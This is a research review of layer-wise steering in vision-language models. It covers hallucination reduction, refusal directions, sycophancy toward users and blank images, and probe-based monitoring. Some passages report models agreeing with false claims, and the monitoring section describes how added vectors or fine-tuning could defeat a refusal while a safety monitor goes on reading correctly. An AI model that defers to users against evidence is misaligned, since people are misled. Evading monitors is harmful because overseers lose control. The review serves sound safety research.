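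A gain on POPE does not guarantee a gain on CHAIR, or vice versa. In POPE, the model must answer yes or no about a given object, whereas a model writing a caption can leave out an object it is unsure about or stop sooner. A vector that makes captions end early can therefore lower CHAIR_S without changing any answer on POPE. A vector that makes the model more likely to say "yes" can raise POPE accuracy if the model's usual error is to overlook objects. In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs*, Shi, Yang and Liu (2026) describe their method's gains on yes/no questions as relatively limited. They warn that optimising the vector can leave the model giving the same answer to every question.

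### A direction from runs with and without the image

To build a "visual" direction, researchers compare the model's activations with and without the image while keeping the text the same. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *REVIS*, feed the model a correct caption in both runs and record the residual stream at the final token. The average difference is the raw visual vector:

v_raw = mean(h[image, correct caption] − h[no image, correct caption])

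Like other averaged vectors, this one can't supply details of a particular image, such as a banana being blue. At best, it can make the model rely more on whatever information the image tokens provide.

The vector also contains some of the language prior. The researchers estimate the prior from two runs without an image, one with a caption that includes invented objects and one with a refusal such as "I don't see any image here":

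v_prior = mean(h[no image, invented objects] − h[no image, refusal])

They report that the two vectors point in similar directions in the deep layers. This is probably because both comparisons contrast a model that is ready to describe a scene with one that has nothing to describe. Adding v_raw may therefore make the model more likely to name objects in general, including objects that are not in the image.

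In the tests, results with v_raw got worse quickly once the steering strength passed 0.5. At about 0.7, the model repeated itself endlessly or wrote nothing. CHAIR then fell to zero, because an empty caption contains no hallucinated objects.

### Removing the prior by projection

REVIS removes the part of v_raw that lies along v_prior:

v_vis = v_raw − [(v_raw · v_prior) / ‖v_prior‖²] v_prior

In two dimensions, let v_raw = (5, 1) and v_prior = (2, 2). Their dot product is 12 and the squared length of v_prior is 8, so the part to remove is 1.5 × (2, 2) = (3, 3). This leaves v_vis = (2, −2), which is at right angles to v_prior.

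The projection removes the language prior only from the vector that the method adds, not from the activation it is added to. It also shortens the vector, from 5.1 to 2.8 in the example, so the same strength setting changes the activation less. Wu, Shi and colleagues argue that removing the prior makes the vector stable at a strength of 1.6, but part of the stability may come from its shorter length. Comparing the original and projected vectors at equal lengths would show how much each factor contributes.

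To choose the layer, they ask the model yes/no questions about 100 photographs and save its states for right and wrong answers. They define a state's risk as its negative cosine similarity to v_vis:

R(h) = −cos(h, v_vis)

The method searches from the top layer down and chooses the first layer where the wrong answers have a higher average risk than the right ones. During captioning, a gate adds the vector only when the current state's risk exceeds a threshold set from the right answers. The more detailed version of the algorithm adds a line that instead picks the layer with the largest gap, which may be a different layer.

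The search selected layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 62 of 64 in the 32-billion-parameter version, and the second-to-last layer in two LLaVA models. These layers are much later than the ones that work for edits to image tokens, but REVIS instead edits the position that is about to produce the next word.

### One layer against all layers

The main comparison is with VTI, a method from 2024 that adds a vector at every layer. VTI derives the vector from the difference between correct and hallucinated captions. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with captions of up to 512 tokens, were:

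| Measure | Unmodified | VTI, all layers | REVIS, layer 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR_S (lower is better) | 31.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| CHAIR_I (lower is better) | 8.1% | 7.5% | 8.2% |
| POPE accuracy, adversarial | 87.1% | 85.3% | 87.8% |
| MM-Vet, general ability | 70.2 | 56.4 | 72.2 |

In LLaVA-1.5, REVIS reduced CHAIR_S from 54% to 30%, and VTI reduced it to 35%. Both methods also reduced general ability, as measured by MM-Vet, but REVIS did less damage. The score fell from 35.9 to 33.5 with REVIS and to 32.9 with VTI.

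These results do not show that steering at one layer is better than steering at all layers. VTI also uses a different vector, has no gate and edits the vision encoder, and any of these differences could explain its worse results. Adding v_vis at every layer, with the same total strength, would test this directly. The gate certainly matters in some models, because LLaVA-1.5 got stuck repeating the word "until" without it.

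The reduction in Qwen2.5-VL is also small in absolute terms. The CHAIR test used only 100 photographs, so the fall from 31% to 25% is six captions. At strengths of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, CHAIR_S was 26%, 29%, 25% and 30%, which looks like noise about as large as the reduction itself. REVIS's score is about 19% lower than the unmodified model's and about 14% lower than that of the best competitor in the same test, which scored 29%. The abstract, however, presents the 19% as a reduction against the best existing methods.

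On POPE's adversarial questions, REVIS made the model more likely to confirm objects that were not in the image. The share of present objects that the model recognised rose from 79.9% to 86.4%, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. Since half of the questions concern absent objects, the share of those to which the model wrongly answered "yes" must have nearly doubled, from about 5.7% to 10.8%.

The choice of layer may explain this. Depending on how the paper numbers layers, layer 27 is the last or second-to-last in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. So close to the output, the vector may work mostly by shifting word scores, including that of "yes", rather than by reviving suppressed visual information, which is the researchers' explanation. At high strength, steering made LLaVA-1.5 answer a request for a description with "image.jpg", which also looks as if it directly favours certain words.

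Wu, Shi and colleagues compared layer 27 with only layers 23 to 26, using a strength they had tuned for layer 27. CHAIR_S was between 29% and 37% in those layers. In their LLaVA-NeXT comparison, the POPE scores at four of the five layers equal the unmodified model's to two decimal places, so the gate probably never opened on the POPE questions at those layers. The fifth layer may have performed best because it was the only one where the method changed any answers.

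### Learning the direction from perturbed image embeddings

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, try to get a cleaner direction by learning how to disturb the image. Their method, MESA, works in four steps:

1. Degrade each photograph by adding noise, masking, blurring or shuffling its pieces, and record how the model's first-word probabilities change. Include a run with no image.
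2. Train a small network to add a bounded disturbance to the image tokens as they enter the backbone. One part of the training objective rewards output like that from the degraded photographs, and another keeps the probabilities of less likely words close to the original.
3. At each layer, subtract the disturbed activations from the normal ones, and take the main direction of these differences across many photographs.
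4. Add that direction to the generated tokens at every layer.

The researchers applied the vectors at all layers without searching for the best layers. On 1,000 photographs, MESA reduced CHAIR_S from 48.8% to 31.0% in LLaVA-1.5 and from 38.7% to 29.0% in Qwen-VL. It also raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions about COCO photographs from 75.6% to 83.2%.

An ablation casts some doubt on the explanation for why the method works. When the disturbance was trained only to preserve the output, the resulting direction still lowered CHAIR_S to 41.6%. Training it only to imitate degraded images lowered CHAIR_S less, to 46.4%. Nothing in the first objective should make the disturbance cause hallucination, so the resulting direction should not work well against it. A test with random directions would therefore be useful.

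### Setting the strength token by token

Most words in a caption hardly depend on the image. In "a banana on a table and", the word "table" may depend on the image, but "and" probably does not. *Steer Where It Matters* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by feeding the model its own caption with and without the image and comparing each word's probability. A small fraction of the words accounted for most of the difference.

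Their method, TLVS, uses this twice. It builds a vector at each layer from the contrast between the 5% of tokens that the image affects most and the 5% that it affects least, then refines the vectors on captions that people have corrected. While the model writes, TLVS runs it with and without the image at every step and measures how far the two sets of word probabilities differ:

V_t = KL(p[with image] ‖ p[without image])

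KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. TLVS converts V_t into a strength between 0 and 1.5. With the published settings, a word with a roughly average V_t of 0.09 gets a strength of 0.14, while a word with a V_t of 1.5 gets 1.39. A further cap lowers the strength when the model is already confident.

Zhang, Li and colleagues edit every layer except the first and last, and do not compare layers. CHAIR_S fell from 46.0% to 31.2% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 24.0% to 12.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. POPE scores rose by 4.7 points in LLaVA but only 0.4 in Qwen. The method runs the model twice per token, which raises the time per token from 31 to 64 milliseconds.

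### Optimising one vector on one example

OSGA, a method by Shi and colleagues, optimises a single vector on one example. To choose the example, it samples several captions for each photograph in a pool and picks the photograph whose captions vary most in their amount of hallucination. It then adjusts the vector to make a good caption more likely and a hallucinated one less likely. A penalty keeps the vector near an "anchor", the difference between the embedding of the photograph and that of a picture generated from the model's own caption. OSGA adds the optimised vector to all image tokens at one layer, which requires almost no extra computation per word.

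On 500 photographs, CHAIR_S fell from 53.0% to 28.8% in LLaVA-1.5. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the average of the two CHAIR measures fell only from 14.9% to 13.3%. The researchers were cautious about yes/no questions, but LLaVA-1.5's average POPE accuracy on COCO photographs rose from 79.8% to 86.3%.

They tested steering at each layer of LLaVA-1.5 but do not state which layer gave these results. With strengths below 1, hallucination fell whichever layer they steered. With larger strengths, it fell sharply when they steered layers 1 to 5, rose for layers 10 to 22, and fell slightly for layers after 25. This broadly fits the evidence that edits to LLaVA's image tokens have most influence in the early layers. The rise in the middle layers may occur because that is where object information moves to the text positions, and the large vector has distorted the tokens it comes from.

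The evidence on general ability is more limited for these three methods than for REVIS. MESA's main experiments add GPT-4o's ratings of answers to 60 varied questions, TLVS adds tests of visual reasoning and illusions, and OSGA adds questions about counting, position and colour. None of these evaluations includes a broad test such as MM-Vet, so they could miss a loss of general ability like VTI's.

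### Steering at layers found by causal tracing

In *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) chose their layers by first finding where the model processes objects, which none of the methods above did. They showed LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat 500 COCO photographs and asked whether each contained a particular object, which it always did. They then ran causal tracing with noise over the whole image, and scored each restored activation by its recovery rate (RR), the share of the lost probability of "yes" that it brought back.

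They repeated this for attention outputs, MLP outputs and whole residual streams at every layer, for seven groups of tokens. Attention outputs at the last position had a strong effect in the middle layers. Attention from the last position also rose sharply in these layers, around layer 15, towards the object's patches and its name in the question. The important MLP outputs were at the object's patches in early layers, at the object's name in middle layers, and at the last position near the top.

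All the correct answers were "yes", so an activation could score well by pushing the model towards "yes" in general, without carrying information about the object. Repeating the test with absent objects would distinguish these two cases.

Their steering method, Intermediate Representation Injection, saves the attention and MLP outputs with the highest recovery rates at the last position. It adds them again at later layers that also have high recovery rates. For attention, the new output at layer l is

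ã(l) = a(l) + λ Σ RR_k a(k), summed over the chosen layers k below l

The method then rescales ã(l) to the length of a(l). It needs no vector from other images because it only reuses what the model has just computed. If the model misread the image in the middle layers, the method will repeat the mistake.

In the abstract of the version published at AAAI in 2026, Li, Ye and colleagues claim consistent gains across five models and five benchmarks. They also take these gains as validation of the tracing. Gains over the unmodified model are weak evidence for that, because strengthening middle-layer outputs might help whichever layers they come from. Showing that the traced layers are better than others would require injecting outputs from untraced layers into the same targets, at the same strength, and getting smaller gains.

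### Vectors made from text alone

A steering vector made without images may still improve a model's answers about images. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes experiments with PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3, whose backbones began as text-only models. For each concept, the researchers wrote 20 sentences such as "There are three apples" and ran them through the text-only model. In the simplest version, the vector is the average activation at the key words ("three") minus the average at the other words.

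They first switched off attention to the image above each layer to see where the model still needed the image. This narrowed the search in PaliGemma2-3B to layers 5 to 20 of 26. They then chose the layer and steering strength on one benchmark and kept them for the others, adjusting only whether to steer image tokens, text tokens or both.

The largest gain was in counting simple 3D shapes, where Idefics3-8B rose from 59.8% to 94.0%, a gain of 34.2 percentage points (57% in relative terms). The largest gain on spatial relations between household objects was 15.8 points. Both are best cases. Overall, the simple averaging method gained 7.6 points, compared with 1.0 for the best prompt.

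The model cannot have made these gains by mentioning fewer things, since each question has one right answer. The counting vector cannot contain the count either, because the same vector has to work for pictures with different numbers of objects. It may strengthen number-related processing that the backbone learned from text but rarely applies to images, or it may just help the model give its answer as a number. Testing random vectors of the same length and checking how many of the original errors were in the wrong format would help to decide between these explanations.

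### Fewer hallucinations or fewer mentions

Caption length has a large effect on CHAIR_S. In Wu, Shi and colleagues' experiments, unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 31% with a limit of 512 tokens, 28% with a limit of 128 and 14% with a limit of 64. Shortening the captions lowered the score far more than REVIS did.

VTI gets part of its benefit in this way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave the steered and unsteered models the same caption and measured how far the best next word led the token that ends the text. VTI narrowed this lead, so the model stopped sooner. They also report object recall, the share of the annotated objects that the captions mention. The table collects the results for LLaVA-1.5, with the VTI figures taken from the MESA experiments:

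| Method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Object recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTI | 48.8 → 40.7% | 13.4 → 12.0% | 77.7 → 75.1% | 98.7 → 80.3 |
| MESA | 48.8 → 31.0% | 13.4 → 8.6% | 77.7 → 75.8% | 98.7 → 93.5 |
| TLVS | 46.0 → 31.2% | 12.8 → 9.7% | 78.9 → 82.2% | not reported |
| OSGA | 53.0 → 28.8% | 14.0 → 7.7% | 81.0 → 77.3% | not reported |
| REVIS | 54.0 → 30.0% | 15.8 → 14.2% | not reported | not reported |

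The gains are not directly comparable, because the studies used different photographs and even the unmodified model's CHAIR_S varies by 8 points between studies.

TLVS has the strongest evidence that it does more than make the model mention fewer objects, since recall rose while hallucination fell. In its ablation on AMBER, another captioning benchmark, steering with a fixed strength reduced the share of annotated objects that LLaVA-1.5 mentioned from 50.3% to 44.5%. Adapting the strength to each token raised this to 51.8% and reduced hallucination further. In Qwen2.5-VL, though, TLVS lowered recall on the COCO captions from 86.7% to 83.9%.

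MESA controls for both recall and length. Its captions were 5% shorter than the original model's, which is unlikely to account for a 36% fall in CHAIR_S. OSGA controls for recall, which matters because a lower CHAIR_S can come with lower recall. Vectors from randomly chosen training examples gave a slightly lower CHAIR_S than the vector from the selected example (24.6% against 25.8%), but their recall was only 67.4%, compared with 77.6%.

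REVIS controls for neither, and its CHAIR figures are somewhat concerning. In LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a hallucination fell by 44%, but the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell by only 10%. We would expect this if the steered captions named fewer objects of every kind, but it could also happen if the remaining hallucinations were concentrated in fewer captions. Comparing the steered captions with unsteered ones cut to the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

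## Where refusal and sycophancy depend on depth

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a home-made weapon and asks, "How do I make this?" To refuse, the model has to identify what the photograph shows, recognise that the request is harmful, and turn that recognition into a refusal. If any of these three steps fails, the model starts to help, so the reply doesn't show which one failed.

A model can fail to refuse at any of three steps. At the first, it mistakes the weapon for a plumbing part. At the second, it identifies the weapon but treats the request as an ordinary craft question. At the third, the harm may be readable in the activations, but the model still writes a helpful answer. This third failure is possible because language models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, according to earlier work that *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) reviews.

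Refusals are also ambiguous, because a model may refuse a harmless question when the image doesn't contain the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) builds a separate steering direction for this kind of refusal. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) reports that refusal rates shift when a user attaches an image, even a blank one. A rise in refusals is therefore weak evidence that a model has become better at recognising harm.

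### Steering refusal inside the vision encoder

Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, looked for safety-related structure in the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-4B. They ran 100 safe and 100 unsafe inputs through the model, pooled each layer's activations into one vector per input, and measured the angles between these vectors:

separation = mean angle(safe, unsafe) − mean angle(safe, safe)

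They also computed a version that subtracts the mean angle between unsafe inputs. Layers 7–10 and 18–22 of the encoder stood out. At layer 20, the safe and unsafe groups hardly overlapped along the line joining their averages.

They then steered along that line. At each chosen layer, they changed the size or sign of every image token's component along it. They counted refusals of harmful images and of difficult safe ones:

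| Edit | Refusals of unsafe images | Refusals of safe images |
|---|---|---|
| none | 84% | 32% |
| layers 7–10, one direction | 94% | 60% |
| layers 7–10, opposite direction | 96% | 88% |
| layers 18–20, range over all settings | 80–84% | 20–66% |

Steering at layers 7–10 could also weaken refusal, which matters for anyone who lets others edit a model's activations. At layers 18–20, steering hardly changed refusals of unsafe images at any strength, even though the two groups were easy to tell apart there. As with emotions in the language backbone, being able to tell groups apart at a layer did not necessarily mean that steering would work there. However, one setting at layers 18–20 doubled the refusals of safe images.

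The gain in safety at layers 7–10 is much smaller than the change in behaviour. Refusals of unsafe images rose by at most 12 points, while refusals of safe images rose by 56. All the rates are even numbers, which suggests 50 images per group, so the 12 points would be six images. The unedited model refused 84% of unsafe images in this experiment but 72% in another in the same paper, so the baseline varies by as much as the gain.

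Opposite edits both raised refusal, which is also odd, because a direction that carried only harmfulness should raise refusal one way and lower it the other. The edits may instead have altered the image representation in a way the backbone could not interpret. A second test by Karamat and colleagues makes this plausible. When they shrank all activations in layers 7–10 by 15%, without using any safety direction, the model went from refusing none of a set of ordinary captioned photographs to refusing all of them.

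A random direction of the same size would have been a useful control, but the paper reports none. Asking the model to describe the images under each edit would show whether it still perceived them correctly. The researchers tested general ability on 100 MMLU questions after the scaling edits and found no change. But MMLU has no images, so an edit to the vision encoder could not have affected the score.

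Earlier layers may also be easier to steer because Qwen3-VL has side routes that carry features from intermediate encoder layers to the backbone. An edit at layer 18 cannot change features taken from lower layers, so some of the original image information still reaches the backbone, whereas an edit at layer 7 affects all features taken from above it. If this is the reason, encoders without such side routes may not show the same difference. Karamat and colleagues found broadly similar geometry in InternVL2.5-4B, but they steered only Qwen3-VL-4B.

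### Harmful words and harmful pictures

Even if the encoder represents a harmful object well, the backbone has to connect it to a refusal, and most backbones were trained to refuse using text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested how well this training carries over to images, using ten models, eight image conditions and three kinds of query. Five of the ten models refused harmful text more than 90% of the time under every image condition, but when a harmful image came with a benign query, nine refused less than 26% of the time.

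Low refusal in the second case is not always a failure, because it may be reasonable to answer a benign question about a disturbing photograph. Comparing responses to the same neutral query is more informative. In that comparison, refusal rates ranged across models from 10 to 93% for natural harmful images and from 61 to 100% for pictures of harmful written text. The models evidently connect harm to refusal more reliably when they read it as words. But the pictures of text may also convey a harmful intention more clearly than the photographs, since a written request states what the user wants.

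*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the cause in the layers it associates with refusal. In text requests that models reliably refused, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text. When models failed to refuse an unsafe image paired with safe text, the harmful image tokens received only 2.98% of the attention to the image. The paper identified those tokens with LatentLens, Krojer and colleagues' method for reading image tokens.

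These percentages are hard to compare because they have different denominators. If one word in a 20-word request is harmful, equal attention to every word would give it 5%. If 10 of 576 image tokens show a harmful object, equal attention would give them 1.7%. On those invented numbers, both harmful words and harmful patches would get more than an equal share. Dividing each percentage by its equal share would make the comparison fairer. Including unsafe images that the models refused would also show whether low attention accompanies failure to refuse or is normal for images.

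*Compositional Unalignment* cites a finding that the refusal signal in the activations collapses in the middle layers when the image and the text conflict. Together with the attention results, this suggests that the second step often fails in the backbone, between recognising an object and treating the request as harmful. It raises the question of whether strengthening the refusal signal in later layers could repair the failure.

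### Using refusal directions from text on images

For text-only models, Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether such a direction also works for images. They used 100 malicious and 100 benign text requests, kept those that the model refused and accepted respectively, and compared the activations at the last position:

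d = mean(h[refused]) − mean(h[accepted])

They rescaled d to length 1 and first tried strengthening the component along d that each image input already had. In most layers, this made the models refuse more unsafe images than safe ones, but it also caused many false refusals. At layer 10, Gemma 3 4B refused 96.4% of safe images.

The false refusals arise because any image can shift the last position along d. Suppose a safe photograph has a component of 4 along d and an unsafe one has a component of 6. Strengthening these components pushes both towards refusal. If an image with no meaningful content has a component of 5, subtracting that 5 from both leaves −1 for the safe photograph and +1 for the unsafe one, so they now differ in sign.

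D'Incà and colleagues estimate this shared component from randomly coloured images without any objects. Their method, MARS, subtracts the average activation μ for those images and then steers only if the remaining component is positive:

c = (h − μ) · d

The length of the push is the distance from h − μ to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted text and one for refused text. The value of c decides only whether to push, so a safe image with c just above zero can receive a full push towards refusal. This may account for some of the remaining false refusals.

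MARS also chooses its layer using text alone, apart from the average for coloured images. It scores each layer on whether other text prompts give a similar direction, how well the layer separates harmful from harmless text, and how clearly harmless text falls on the accepted side. The table shows results on 5,000 pairs of safe and unsafe images that the models had to caption. The last column shows what happened without the subtraction of μ:

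| Model | Layer | Refusals of unsafe images | Refusals of safe images | Safe images, no subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 26 | 18.2 → 43.3% | 0.1 → 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 22 | 0.2 → 68.1% | 0.1 → 7.3% | 99.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 25 | 11.2 → 70.4% | 0.5 → 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 23 | 14.2 → 78.5% | 0.1 → 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22 | 22.9 → 51.1% | 0.1 → 0.6% | 5.3% |

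MARS applies the same rule to every picture, so the difference between Qwen3-VL's 78.5% and 2.2% for the two groups must come from the model's own activations. By layer 23, the last position evidently carries information related to harm, which the model doesn't usually act on when asked for a caption. Describing an unsafe image can be harmless, so a caption of one isn't necessarily a failure.

The method even worked in LLaVA-1.5 13B, which refused only about a third of the malicious text requests. Its refusals of unsafe images rose by 28.1 points. Results were more uneven on unsafe videos, where refusals rose from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5, even though InternVL3.5 had improved greatly on images.

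Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models kept their accuracy. D'Incà and colleagues attribute the drop to modest over-refusal, but Qwen3.5 refused only 0.6% of safe photographs. Exam questions often use charts and diagrams, and plain coloured images may be a poor baseline for these.

The evidence that layers 22 to 26 are the best place for the edit is weaker, because the researchers did not test the complete method on images at each layer separately. Steering every layer at once was clearly worse. It halved InternVL3.5's accuracy on a harder version of MMMU and left Gemma 3 refusing only 0.8% of unsafe images. Gemma 3's text had perhaps broken down, since the researchers recognised refusals by phrases such as "I'm sorry" and would not have counted nonsense. When they dropped one of the three selection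 scores, the method chose a different layer in InternVL3.5, where the model refused 96.3% of unsafe images and 21.5% of safe ones. Whether that layer is better depends on how many false refusals are acceptable.

### User pressure and attention to video

Sycophancy means that a model agrees with the user against the evidence, for example by calling the blue banana yellow because the user is sure it is. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) studied this with videos in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*. They presented plausible false claims, such as "mincing" for "slicing", as the observations of someone who had studied the video carefully, and asked the model whether it agreed.

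People rejected 89.6% of the false claims and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%. The other ten models rejected between 25.5% and 48.1%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Instruction-tuned models did worse than their base models: 29.1% against 37.8% for Qwen2-VL-7B, and 25.7% against 32.4% for the 2-billion-parameter version. The test has no matching set of true claims, so it can't distinguish deference to the user from a general tendency to answer "agree".

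To see where the video loses influence, Sethuraman and colleagues measured the share of attention that the last position gives to video tokens at each layer ℓ. They compared a neutral question with a prompt containing a false claim:

Δ(ℓ) = share with the claim − share with the neutral question

In the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, the share fell by a similar amount at all depths, 1.9 percentage points on average. The drop was larger in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 5 points on average, and was concentrated in the late layers. In these two models, the share barely changed in layers 0 to 5, then the drop grew to about 15 points at layer 27, the last.

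This result is correlational, as Sethuraman and colleagues stress, and the two prompts differ in more than pressure. "How many people are in this video?" requires the model to inspect the video, but a prompt with a claim also adds a detailed sentence to read. Any attention to that sentence leaves less for the video. Using a true claim with the same wording would test whether the drop is related to the model being misled. The sample size is also unclear, since the paper gives 300 videos in one place and refers to "all three videos" in another.

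The model may give in to the user before the late layers. By then, as with still images, the text positions may already hold the information the model needs. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that in text-only models, a small set of early attention heads carries the user's opinion, although previous studies had seen the answer shift in later layers. Different heads are involved when the user only asks "Are you sure?" without offering an answer. If video models work similarly, the late drop in attention could result from something in much earlier layers.

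The depth also varies across studies. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) also found that pressure draws attention away from the image and towards social cues in the text, but the shift peaked in layers 10 to 25. The kind of sycophancy may matter as well. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) distinguish three kinds in language models. A classifier given only the replies identified the kind 57.8% of the time, but the kinds were perfectly separable in the activations from layer 14 onward.

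An experiment on the input gives stronger evidence that a forceful prompt can make a model disregard what it is shown. Sethuraman and colleagues replaced real videos with random noise in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and measured the change in next-word probabilities by KL divergence. The divergence was 1.98 with neutral prompts but 0.10 with prompts that suggested an answer, so in the second case the video barely affected the output. Because the experiment changes the input, it supports a causal claim, but it doesn't show at which layer the video's influence was lost. Blocking attention to the video in the late layers, with and without a false claim in the prompt, would address that.

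Poor perception could plausibly also make a model easier to mislead, but the evidence for this is slight. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the vision encoders of 12 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models whose encoders better predicted activity in the early visual cortex (the brain areas V1 to V3 in the title) were less likely to give in to users who contradicted them (correlation −0.441). With only 12 models, a standard significance test gives p ≈ 0.15, although the paper's bootstrap interval just excludes zero. Of the 30 pairings of a brain region with a type of manipulation, one was significant at the 5% level, and one or two would be expected by chance.

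### Answering questions about a blank image

A model may also give the kind of answer a user expects when nobody has pressed it to. Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, replaced photographs with plain black images and asked nine models the original questions, 1,000 each. They call their method a "Tri-Layer" framework, but its layers are three diagnostic levels and have nothing to do with the depth of the network:

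1. Does the model register the blank? It passes if the black image makes a statement such as "The image is completely black" at least 4.5 times as likely per token.
2. Does the output depend on the image? This level requires a large enough KL divergence between the word probabilities with the real image and with the black one.
3. Does the model answer the question or refuse?

| Outcome | Registers the blank | Output depends on the image | Response | Share of cases |
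|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | no | not considered | either | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | yes | no | either | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | yes | yes | answers | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | yes | yes | refuses | 47.8% |

Earlier versions of the paper put visual sycophancy at 75.9% because they counted many explicit refusals as answers. The corrected figure still depends on the cut-off at the second level, falling from 35.8% to 14.7% as the cut-off moves from 0.5 to 2.0. It also excludes another 13% of all cases, in which the model registered the blank image and answered anyway. Hong and Quan class these as language shortcuts because the image made little difference to the output.

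Individual models also differed widely from the average. Visual sycophancy accounted for 71.8% of Pixtral-12B's cases, but only 3.9% and 0.9% in the two Qwen3-VL models. Within the same generation, larger models had a higher share. It rose from 25.5% to 40.1% between the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, and from 34.3% to 48.0% between the smaller and larger versions of Llama-3.2-Vision. Hong and Quan suggest that a change in post-training explains Qwen3-VL's improvement, although other things also changed between the generations.

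"Sycophancy" is a loose name for this behaviour, because the test involves no pressure from a user. Some questions also have a likely answer without any picture, and the method counts a sensible guess as a failure to refuse. Still, the replies can be misleading. Of the 25 cases of visual sycophancy that two readers coded the same way, 20 contained a direct answer with no hint that the image was blank.

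In the part of the study that concerns network layers, Hong and Quan trained linear probes to distinguish real from black images at the last text position. In eight of the nine models, the probes were at least 99.6% accurate from the first layer onward. In Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, accuracy began at 19% and reached 100% by layer 4. That model receives the image through cross-attention layers, so before the first of these, a question has the same text vector with either image. A probe that has learned the label for a question with one image will then mislabel the same question with the other, which would explain a score well below the 50% expected from guessing.

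The difference between a real and a black image is therefore readable almost everywhere, even in models that go on to invent an answer. To find the layer that determines whether a model answers or refuses, one could take the last position's activations from a run where it refuses on a black image and patch them, one layer at a time, into a run where it answers.

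## What a location allows one to do in monitoring, editing and training

The usefulness of a claim about particular layers depends on whether someone wants to monitor the model there, edit it there, or train only those layers. A probe that distinguishes a black image from a real one could serve as an alarm, even at a layer that plays no part in the model's decision to answer. An engineer who wants to stop the model from inventing answers needs more than a working probe, because changing that layer may have no effect.

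### Monitoring

A monitor reads activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when it detects a certain property, such as a weapon in the picture. It needs a layer where that property can be read with few false alarms on the kind of inputs the model receives in deployment, but the model need not use the information at that layer. For example, a weapon monitor could read the image tokens at the final layer, where they still hold the picture's content but can no longer affect the first word of the answer.

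A monitor's reading can mislead an operator who treats it as a forecast of what the model will do. Suppose a monitor reads the image tokens at layer 12, and in every test so far the model has refused whenever the monitor found a weapon. An attacker may be able to turn the refusal into help by adding a vector at the last position, which changes nothing the monitor reads because the image tokens come earlier in the sequence. Fine-tuning only the later layers could do the same. In both cases the monitor would still identify the weapon correctly, but the model would no longer refuse. The operator can test the forecast by removing the direction the monitor reads and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If it doesn't, the forecast rests on a correlation that may not hold for new inputs or a retrained model.

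Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used separate criteria to choose layers for detection and for steering. They studied deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model with 32 layers. For detection, they took the earliest layer where a difference-of-means probe reached its highest cross-validated AUROC. For steering, they took transcripts without the behaviour, added a vector to the transcript's tokens, and asked the model whether the behaviour was present. With PD as the probability of "yes" minus that of "no", the score is

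NIE = (PD[steered] − PD[absent]) / (PD[present] − PD[absent])

"Absent" and "present" refer to unsteered transcripts without and with the behaviour. A score of 1 means that steering moved the model's judgement by the full difference between them. Bajwa and Poesio chose the five neighbouring layers with the highest total score, because the effect was spread over several layers. The AUROCs in the table are the best of five probes:

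| Property | Detection layer | Steering layers | AUROC, data like the training set | AUROC, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 11–15 | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| High stakes | 20 | 6–10 | 0.996 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 6–10 | 0.976 | 0.879 |

For high stakes and sycophancy, the best steering layers come well before the detection layer, as they did in two of the three omni-modal models that Wang and colleagues tested. This may be partly because Bajwa and Poesio added the vector only to the transcript. The model gave its verdict at a later position, so attention heads in later layers had to carry the change there. An edit at layer 20 may come too late for that, as it often does with image tokens.

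For anyone building a monitor, the last column matters more than the exact layer. Probes could detect deception almost perfectly at any layer from 11 to 20. They also did well on new scenarios where, as in training, the honest and deceptive replies were worded identically and only the context made one a lie. When the wording differed, the best AUROC fell to 0.706. The replies in these tests were also written in advance, so even a high score doesn't show that a probe would detect a lie the model generated itself.

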